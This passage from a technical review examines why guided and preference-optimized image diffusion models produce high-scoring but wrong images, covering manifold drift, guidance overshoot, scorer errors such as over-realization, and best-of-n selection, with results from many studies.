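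This is good evidence that robust guidance makes better pictures, but weaker evidence that it makes fewer pictures of the wrong class. The survey asked which image was "more realistic, and more aligned to the description", so a vote could reflect either quality. The diffusion model also received the class label directly in both versions, so it probably generated the right object most of the time without guidance from a classifier. The choice of classifier would then have had little effect on how often the object was correct.

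Kawar and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that ordinary training does not determine the gradients of a classifier's raw outputs, because adding the same function g(x) to the output for every class changes these gradients without changing the loss. This matters less for guidance, which uses the gradient of the log-probability, where g(x) cancels out. A better argument is that training on natural images provides little information about directions that leave the manifold.

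### Why robust gradients look like the class

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, develop that argument. One way to train a robust classifier f is to penalize the size of its gradient. The penalty splits into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it:

loss + λ‖∇f‖² = loss + λ‖∇f along the manifold‖² + λ‖∇f perpendicular to it‖².

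The classifier's gradient must have a part along the manifold, because the output has to change as one natural image turns into another. The training images do not vary perpendicular to the manifold, so the perpendicular part of the gradient can shrink with almost no loss of accuracy. The remaining gradient points along the manifold, towards other natural images, and therefore shows recognizable features.

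Their measurements on CIFAR-10 follow this pattern. As they strengthened the penalty, random changes perpendicular to the manifold affected the output less and less, while the effect of changes along it stayed roughly constant. When they strengthened the penalty further, changes along the manifold also had less effect, and accuracy dropped steeply. They approximated the manifold with a compression network, so the separation between the two kinds of change is not exact.

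The middle of this range is best for guidance because the classifier is accurate there and its gradient looks like the class. But robust training in this middle range barely changes how the classifier responds to natural variation, so if that response was wrong for some natural images, the penalty doesn't correct it.

Srinivas and colleagues also prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier highlights only the parts of an image that carry information about the label. In their example of cats and dogs, the background is irrelevant because both animals appear in front of every kind of background. But in a collection where feeders mostly appear with hummingbirds, a feeder does carry information about the label, so even an ideal classifier's gradient could show one. A person would probably find that gradient convincing, because the feeder would be recognizable, natural and associated with the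 class.

Adversarial training also protects only a small region around each training image, within which it trains the classifier to give every image the same label. A 128-by-128 colour image has 49,152 pixel values, so a change with an L2 norm of 0.5, spread evenly, alters each value by about 0.002. A photograph of a feeder with a hummingbird differs from one without by far more than this, so the training does not directly constrain how the classifier labels one relative to the other. It can even make a mistake more stable, because the classifier may then also mislabel every slightly altered version of the empty feeder. This is consistent with the results on ImageNet-A, where adversarial training did not help ResNet-50.

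### Keeping guided images near the manifold

Other methods constrain the sampler without changing the classifier. Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion (MPGD) applies the gradient directly to the clean-image estimate x̂₀ and can then pass the result through an autoencoder, a compression network that keeps the estimate close to images the network can reproduce. In Shen and colleagues' test with text prompts, this version had a CLIP score of 25.1, compared with 25.9 for the unconstrained FreeDoM, and its images tended to leave out parts of the prompt.

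Lee and Lee trace much of the drift to what the diffusion network predicts. In their notation, t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image. A network that predicts noise has to divide by t to recover the clean image, which multiplies its error by (1 − t)/t, or nine at t = 0.1. A network that predicts the clean image directly avoids this amplification. Lee and Lee tested this on two crossing lines embedded in 512 dimensions, with the same architecture and training throughout. Under strong guidance, 93.3% of samples stayed on the lines when the network predicted clean data, compared with 0.5% when it predicted noise.

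They then built a test with 143 bird species from 30 broader ImageNet classes. The diffusion model received the broader class as a label, and a classifier's gradient steered each image towards one species. A second species classifier judged the results. They also computed the FID between the generated images of a species and real photographs of it. Two models both reached an accuracy of about 26.6%, but the one that predicts clean images had an FID of 32.9 and the one that predicts noise had 38.1. The models also differ in size, and only one works directly on pixels, so the prediction target may not explain the whole gap.

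At this setting, the judge assigned nearly three quarters of the images to a species other than the intended one, even for the model that stayed closest to the manifold. If every image showed a random one of the listed species from the correct broader class, a perfect judge would already find 30/143, or 21%, correct. The judge surely makes some errors, and the researchers chose this level to compare the models fairly, not to show the best that guidance can do. Still, the two models got the species right equally often, so the better model's advantage here is that its birds look more realistic.

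CFG++ addresses drift in classifier-free guidance, which needs no separate classifier. It uses the guided estimate of the clean image but adds back noise predicted without the prompt, which keeps the sampler from overshooting. Esmati, Hyung and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance*, present a successor called AdaMaG. Their starting point is a condition under which adding a guidance direction g leaves the distribution p of images at a given step unchanged:

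∇·g + g·∇ log p = 0.

The first term measures whether g spreads nearby images apart or squeezes them together. The second measures how far g moves images towards more or less probable ones. AdaMaG weakens the part of g parallel to ∇ log p and reduces the rest towards the end of sampling, when the first term grows sharply. With the settings the researchers chose, the strength halfway through sampling is 1/16 of its starting value or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher.

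Guidance that met the condition exactly would leave the distribution unchanged, so AdaMaG only reduces the departure from the condition. The target is the distribution the generator has already learned, so errors in that distribution remain.

The measured gains are mostly in image quality. With the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, AdaMaG lowered the FID from 32.6 to 30.4 at normal strength and from 39.2 to 32.4 at about twice that strength. T2I-CompBench, a test of whether images match detailed prompts, gives a more direct view of correctness:

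| Attribute in the prompt | Stable Diffusion 3 | With AdaMaG |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.737 | 0.813 |
| Texture | 0.713 | 0.779 |
| Shape | 0.579 | 0.581 |
| Position | 0.321 | 0.324 |

Colour and texture improved, perhaps because strong guidance oversaturates images and AdaMaG reduces this. Shape and position hardly changed, and for another generator, Flux, the position score fell slightly. When 30 people judged text match and image quality separately for 30 prompts, they preferred AdaMaG to three other methods on both.

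### Who judges the class

An image can score highly on the guiding classifier because it shows the class or because it exploits the classifier, so the meaning of a result depends on how the class is checked. Lee and Lee surveyed 17 papers on training-free guidance and found that 15 used no measure that would detect off-manifold images. The studies discussed here differ on a related point, which is who or what checks the class.

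| Study | Source of the guidance | Judge of correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Vaeth and colleagues, 2024 | Ball classifier | The same classifier |
| Vaeth and colleagues, 2025 | Face or ball classifier | The same classifier |
| Kawar and colleagues | Noise-trained or robust classifier | People, in one question with realism |
| Shen and colleagues, text prompts | CLIP | A larger CLIP model |
| Ye and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Image classifier | Another classifier |
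| Lee and Lee, birds | Species classifier | A second species classifier |
| Esmati and colleagues | The generator's response to the prompt | Automatic prompt tests and people |

A second classifier can miss errors it shares with the first, as happened with the empty feeders. People are better judges of everyday objects, but they may not be better at distinguishing 143 bird species.

None of these studies reports the share of guided images that are both realistic and of the wrong class. *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025), another method for staying on the manifold, reports the usual two measurements, the FID and the share of images that a classifier assigns to the target class. Both describe the whole set of images, so if the classifier rejects 30% of them, readers can't tell whether those are distorted pictures of the target class or realistic pictures of another. To find out, researchers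 would have to ask people whether each image looks realistic and which class it shows.

### Classifier-free guidance

The obvious reply is to remove the classifier. Ho and Salimans did this in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). They train one network both with and without the class label, by hiding the label in a share of the training examples. *Generative Models* (2026), an overview, gives 10% to 20% as the typical share. During sampling, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the sampler follows

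v(no prompt) + ω · [v(prompt) − v(no prompt)].

At ω = 1 this is the ordinary conditional model, and larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect. The method doesn't use gradients from a separate classifier, so there is no classifier to fool in the usual way. The network also has to learn what whole images of a class look like, whereas a classifier can succeed with the few features that tell classes apart. According to *Generative Models*, the resulting images are significantly better in practice than those from classifier guidance. Modern image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 use this method.

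Classifier-free guidance solves much of the problem for requests that the generator handles well. However, a larger ω still amplifies the errors of the generator's implied classifier, and Stable Diffusion 3's low score for positions shows that it handles some requests poorly. Strong guidance can also push images off the manifold, as shown by Stable Diffusion 3's FID, which worsens from 32.6 at normal strength to 39.2 at high strength.

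*Gradient-Free Classifier Guidance for Diffusion Model Sampling* reports that classifier-free guidance matches the requested class less well than classifier guidance. This comparison may be biased toward classifier guidance if the classifier used for evaluation is similar to the one used for guidance. To improve class matching, the paper proposes adjusting the guidance strength during sampling according to a classifier's confidence, without using its gradient. This removes the most direct route to adversarial patterns, but the classifier can still misdirect sampling when it is confidently wrong.

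Classifier-free guidance also works only for properties covered by the labels or captions the generator was trained on. Kawar and colleagues note that a separate classifier can add new classes without retraining the generator. Lee and Lee needed one because their diffusion models had been trained with the label "hummingbird" but not with labels for individual species. Similarly, few captions describe how much people will like an image, so developers use a scorer trained on human preferences.

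## Preference scores in image generation and the causes of high-scoring failures

To make images that people like, developers use scores to train a generator, guide its sampling or pick the best of several images. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are networks trained on people's judgements of generated images to predict how much people will like an image. Aesthetic Score predicts how attractive an image looks from the image alone, and CLIPScore measures how well the image matches the prompt.

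A bad image can get a high score for three reasons. Optimization may have pushed the image off the manifold, where the score is unreliable. The sampler may have favored high scores more strongly than the reward tilt specifies. Or the generator may produce such images even without optimization, and the scorer rates them too highly. Each cause needs a different remedy.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives the usual explanation for high-scoring failures, which is that strong optimization makes outputs drift into regions that the scorer's training data barely covered. The survey adds that a scorer compresses many qualities into one number, so very different outputs can get the same score. This can also happen when the outputs are on the manifold.

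### Training that leaves the manifold

A flow model turns noise into an image by following a velocity, which a network predicts at every step. FlowDPO trains this network on pairs of images, one preferred and one rejected. In simplified form, it minimizes

error on the preferred image − error on the rejected image.

The network can reduce this difference by predicting the preferred image better, which keeps it near real examples, or by predicting the rejected image worse. In the second case, the objective doesn't determine what the network should produce instead.

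*Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* says that training causes manifold drift if the new model can produce an image that the pretrained model can't. The paper proves that a step with a component perpendicular to the manifold leaves the manifold. This theorem holds for any training loss, but it doesn't imply that every FlowDPO step drifts. The main experiment measures drift as distance from a known surface.

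The surface is a curved sheet in three dimensions, with two bumps as the preferred regions and a dip as the rejected one. Each method fine-tuned the same small flow model for 10,000 steps and then produced 10,000 points. A point counts as on the surface if its height is within 0.15 of the correct value. StrictScore is the average of the last two percentages in each row. A larger β keeps FlowDPO closer to the pretrained model.

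| Training method | In a preferred region | On the surface | Both | StrictScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDPO, β = 1 | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| FlowDPO, β = 100 | 43.4% | 88.2% | 37.7% | 0.629 |
| FlowDPO, β = 1, with KL penalty | 51.7% | 87.4% | 45.7% | 0.666 |
| Preferred examples only | 93.6% | 88.3% | 83.4% | 0.858 |
| ThermoDPO-weighted | 92.7% | 92.2% | 87.6% | 0.899 |

At β = 1, FlowDPO moved nearly all the points above or below the bumps and left none on the surface. ThermoDPO-weighted, the paper's own method, adds a term that ties the model to the preferred examples. It reached 0.899, compared with 0.629 for FlowDPO at its best setting. But training only on the preferred examples reached 0.858, so most of the improvement comes from not pushing the model away from the rejected ones.

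The experiment defines the bumps as preferred, so any point on one of them counts as a success, and a high-scoring failure on the manifold is impossible. The experiment shows that drift alone can ruin the outputs, but not how often a learned scorer is wrong about outputs that have not drifted.

The paper's image experiment also supports drift as the explanation. It trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pairs chosen for how accurately they render text. A text-recognition score checks only the lettering, so a model can ruin the rest of the picture without lowering the score. FlowDPO raised this score from 0.59 to 0.70, but GenEval, which uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions, fell from 0.63 to 0.46. ThermoDPO-weighted raised the text score to 0.87 and GenEval to 0.65. The paper notes that drift is harder to notice with a reward like PickScore, which rates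 the whole image.

In *NormGuard*, Pan, Pang and colleagues (2026) measured drift under PickScore and found that three training methods all made the predicted velocities 5% to 15% longer. If every velocity becomes 10% longer but keeps its direction, the mean squared size of the result grows by about 20%. This appears in the decoded pictures as harsh contrast, sharpened edges and odd white balance.

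They also tested whether the longer velocities increase the reward. On 6,400 samples, lengthening them slightly raised the score for some and lowered it for others, with an average effect close to zero. A training penalty on the excess length improved image quality and kept most of the reward. The harsh look therefore seems to be mostly a by-product of training. Removing it leaves in place whatever did raise the score, whether that was real improvement or an error in PickScore.

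### Visible artefacts

Most of the failures that researchers describe are easy to see. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro in four runs, each with a different reward: a human-preference reward, an object detector, a language model that judges prompt match, and a combination of the first two. All four runs produced clearly unnatural images, with structural artefacts such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

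The researchers then collected 202 pairs of generated images, each with one clean image and one with artefacts. The preference reward, HPS, scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, little more than half. Aesthetic Score did so in 84 pairs and ImageReward in 133. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

A score that ignores artefacts neither rewards nor penalises them, so they must come from something else, possibly drift or the base model. On the WISE benchmark, realism rose from 0.36 for Janus-Pro before training to between 0.41 and 0.48 in the four runs, so training may not have created all the artefacts in the examples. If a pretrained model already draws extra limbs, images with extra limbs are in its M₀, and a constraint that keeps outputs close to that model will not remove them.

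### Guidance that overshoots the reward tilt

Guidance can go wrong even with a perfect scorer. Dandapanthula and Boffi trace the overshoot to an approximation in most practical samplers. Exact guidance follows the gradient of ln h(xₜ), where

h(xₜ) = average of exp(λr(x)) over the clean images x that could lie behind xₜ.

Estimating this average well would take many images at every step, so samplers use a few, often just one. With one image the logarithm cancels the exponential, and the sampler follows λ times the gradient of that image's reward.

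The error has an exact formula when the base distribution is Gaussian. Along one axis, let the base distribution have mean μ and variance s², and let the reward be r(x) = −(x − a)², which is highest at the target a. The exact tilt is again Gaussian. Its mean lies a fraction

2λs² / (1 + 2λs²)

of the way from μ to a, and it keeps a share 1/(1 + 2λs²) of the variance. The one-sample method moves the mean by the fraction

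√(πλs²) · exp(−λs²) · erfi(√(λs²))

and keeps a share exp(−2λs²) of the variance. Here erfi(z) is 2/√π times the integral of exp(t²) from 0 to z.

| λs² | Shift towards a, exact | Shift, one sample | Variance kept, exact | Variance kept, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.26 | 0.14 | 0.002 |

When guidance is weak, the one-sample method nearly matches the exact tilt. At λs² = 1, the exact tilt moves the mean two thirds of the way to the target, while the one-sample method moves it past the target and leaves less than half the correct variance. At λs² = 3, almost no variety remains.

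Exact guidance is gentler early in sampling, when the noisy image could still become many different things. In the Gaussian case it divides the pull by 1 + 2λ times the variance that is still undecided. The one-sample method leaves out this division, so at λs² = 1 it starts out pulling three times too hard. Dandapanthula and Boffi's correction, reward damping, puts the division back:

λₜ = λ / (1 + 2λ · remaining variance).

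Nobody knows the variance of real images in this sense, so in practice people tune s. The benefit of using more samples per step grows slowly. The result with k samples can differ from the one-sample result by at most a constant times √(ln k), so doubling the limit for 8 samples takes 4,096 samples.

The researchers tried damping on the image generator FLUX.1. A reward for blueness turned a picture of an artist by candlelight into a blue image without the artist or the candles. With damping, the image was still very blue but kept both. A reward for brightness in one corner removed a welder, and damping kept the welder in the image. With ImageReward as the reward, an archaeologist appeared without the brush that the prompt implied, and damping restored it. Damping did at least as well as using eight samples per step, with an eighth of the compute, though the evidence here is a set of example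 images.

A bright workshop without a welder may be a plausible picture, and its brightness score is accurate. Some plausible-looking failures therefore come from excessive guidance strength, not scorer error. Damping brings the sampler closer to the exact tilt, but the exact tilt still favours images that the scorer overrates.

Guidance can also shift the distribution less than the exact tilt does. Suppose the base distribution has two equally large, well-separated groups of images, and the reward is constant within each group but R points lower in one than in the other. The reward gradient is then zero within each group, so guidance leaves the split at 50:50. The exact tilt puts a share 1/(1 + e^(−λR)) in the better group, which is 73% for λR = 1. The best of n guided images comes from the better group with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which is 75% for n = 2 and 99.9% for n = 10. Best-of-n can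 therefore find good images that guidance misses, and for the same reason it can also select distant images that the scorer overrates.

### Over-realization

Neither drift nor overshoot can explain a wrong score for an image that nobody optimized. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that mention something the picture should not simply show. For "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", one generator put a tiger on the team's banner, which the researchers call over-realization. Their 698 prompts cover negations ("no horse anywhere in the scene"), things a person only thinks about, comparisons, and things hidden from view, such as words on the far side of a whiteboard. All eight generators tested over-realized, on 41% to 73% of images.

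The scorers were tested on pairs of images, one correct and one over-realized, that the same generator had made from the same prompt with different random noise. Differences between prompts or generators therefore can't explain the results. CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2 each gave the over-realized image the higher score in 64% to 66% of pairs, so picking the higher-scoring image would be less accurate than picking at random. A language-model judge scored the correct image higher in 88% of pairs.

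However, not all the over-realized images are plausible. The researchers call an image "disruptive" if the unwanted object stops the scene from making sense, and "silent" if the scene still makes sense. A coach with a tiger's head is disruptive, and the tiger on the banner is silent. The three scores were higher for the disruptive image in 69% to 72% of the pairs that contained one, but higher for the silent image in only 44% to 50% of its pairs, which is close to chance.

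Negation gives the clearest cases, because an image of a bathroom with a horse in it can look natural and still be wrong if the prompt excluded the horse. CLIPScore averaged higher for images with the forbidden object (0.72) than for those without it (0.66). Average PickScore and HPSv2 scores did not differ between the two groups. VQAScore, which queries a vision-language model about whether the image shows the prompt, averaged 0.32 with the object and 0.85 without it, so it caught most of these errors. On comparisons, however, it scored the over-realized image higher in 75% of pairs.

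The 88% for the language-model judge is probably too favourable. Claude Opus 5 gave the judge's ratings and had also sorted the images into correct and over-realized, so part of the 88% may reflect the model's agreement with its own labels. Those labels did agree with people's labels nearly as well as people agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.70 compared with 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

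The prompts are also unusually hard because, except for the negations, the researchers kept only those that a Google generator had already failed on. They therefore also searched 10,000 prompts written by ordinary users and found that 202, or 2%, belonged to one of the four types. On a larger set of such user prompts, the share of images that the generators over-realized ranged from 28% for comparisons to 80% for hidden things. Judging by their wording, only a small share of requests are affected by this scorer error, but it is frequent among those.

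The generator and the scorer also share this error. Inside three open generators, the word for the unwanted object received 83% to 90% as much attention as it did when the prompt asked for that object. As the bird example showed, conditioning on the request makes search more dangerous when the generator and the scorer make the same mistake.

### Picking from many unmodified samples

Two images are a very small search. A cleaner test of scorer error draws many images from an unmodified generator and selects the one with the highest score. Because the generator is unmodified, further training and guidance cannot have distorted the images. If the scorer ranks a wrong image above a correct one in the same batch, the error is in the scorer.

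In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of search with FLUX.1 on 200 varied prompts, with a budget of about 96 images per prompt. The last column shows the average grade, from 0 to 100, that the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the chosen images.

| Score used to choose | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Language-model grade |
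|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Choosing images by either Aesthetic Score or CLIPScore lowered the other score by only 2% to 3%, an effect Ma and colleagues call verifier hacking. The independent grade still rose in every row, and the scores kept improving when they enlarged the search with the averaged ranking. They contrast search with training on the same rewards, which can make the quality of single images collapse, and note that the selected images stay within the distribution the generator has learned.

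The grade averages five qualities, including originality and emotional resonance, so it could rise while accuracy falls. T2I-CompBench measures accuracy more directly. Choosing images by Aesthetic Score lowered its texture result from 0.63 to 0.58, while choosing by ImageReward raised it to 0.74. Aesthetic Score, which is computed without the prompt, selected attractive images that matched the prompt less well, and a realism constraint would not exclude such images.

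Other searches support the same conclusion, but with weaker tests. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) optimized the starting noise for one reward at a time and found that two independent measures of image quality improved without a collapse in variety. Those measures don't use the prompt either, so they cannot detect a good image that doesn't match it. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) warns that images found by its search could be adversarial examples against the scorer, and suggests using them to train a better one.

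*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, since it checked whether the chosen image was correct. It used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to generate images from 398 prompts that specified objects, numbers, colours and positions. An image counted as correct if a vision-language model and an object detector both accepted it. Neither was used to choose images, except in the last row.

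| How one of 16 images was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| At random | 41.2% |
| PickScore | 46.5% |
| CLIPScore | 47.2% |
| Vision-language model, one yes/no question | 58.8% |
| Perfect choice | 75.6% |

Every scorer beat a random choice, and doubling the number of images to 32 raised the vision-language model's result to 60.3%. Results in this range show no sign of the decline that best-of-n theory predicts when a scorer makes rare errors that rank at the top, but searches over 32 or even 96 images are too small to reveal such errors.

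But common errors lead to many wrong choices. The batch contained a correct image for 75.6% of prompts. In those batches, the vision-language model still chose a wrong image 22% of the time, and PickScore did so 38% of the time. A random choice would have been wrong 46% of the time, so PickScore avoided few of those mistakes. Some of these apparent errors were correct images that the two judges rejected.

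People labelled the images that the vision-language model chose for all the prompts and found 70.4% correct. The judge, also a vision-language model, accepted 34.7% of the incorrect ones, but only 18.8% of the incorrect images from a version of the generator trained with reinforcement learning on GenEval. Bhatnagar explains that an image one vision-language model ranks above 15 others tends to have errors that other such models also miss. Two further vision-language models made the same mistakes. The two generators may also make different kinds of error, so unselected images from the base model would make a cleaner comparison.

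For some prompts, no scorer could have picked a correct image. When a prompt specified a position, such as one object to the left of another, a person who looked through eight images found a correct one for only 52% of prompts. A wrong result on such a prompt usually means that the generator produced no correct image.

### What the remedies correct

A KL penalty mainly addresses drift. On the curved sheet, it raised the share of FlowDPO's points on the surface from 0% to 87%, but far fewer points landed in the preferred regions. It does little to prevent mistakes that the base model already makes often, such as over-realized images. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* compared runs with and without the penalty at the same level of reward and found similar reward hacking in both. The penalty mostly changed how long the runs took to reach that level.

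That comparison relies on visual inspection of images, and other evidence is more favorable to the penalty. The reinforcement-trained generator that Bhatnagar tested was trained with a small KL penalty. People judged 76% of its single images correct on prompts that were not in its training data. A run without the penalty was less accurate on those prompts. GenEval's reward checks for specific objects and properties, so optimizing it mostly produced images that matched the prompts.

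Using several rewards at once addresses scorer error if the scorers make different mistakes. *Explicit Critic Guidance* reports that training on GenEval alone produced correct objects with missing or simplified backgrounds. Plain backgrounds look natural enough, and GenEval does not check backgrounds, so nothing in the training helped preserve detailed ones. Adding a preference reward restored richer scenes. It delayed the shortcuts but did not remove them, and the paper still recommends stopping training early.

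The choice of rewards matters more than their number. PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and both gave higher scores to over-realized images, as CLIPScore did, so averaging the three would correct little. Adding VQAScore would help with negations but make comparisons worse. Hong and colleagues combined a preference reward with an object detector and still got artefacts, because neither scorer reliably penalizes them.

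ArtifactReward, a reward for realism, uses a vision-language model to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. An automatic procedure refined the model's prompt on about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward gave the clean image the higher score in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to five training setups raised the WISE score for realism by 0.10 on average, and the score for consistency with the image prompt by 0.01. This is to be expected, because the reward targets how natural an image is. It removes visible failures, which are most of the failures researchers have described, but hardly changes whether the image shows what the prompt requested.

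Reducing errors on plausible images requires a better scorer. In Bhatnagar's test, replacing PickScore with a vision-language model raised the share of correct choices by 12 percentage points, with the same generator and the same number of images. When people judged one set of choices, increasing the model's size from 8 billion to 38 billion parameters raised the share from 71.1% to 75.4%. The gain from the larger model was less than one point when automatic judges were used and the results were averaged over all possible batches.
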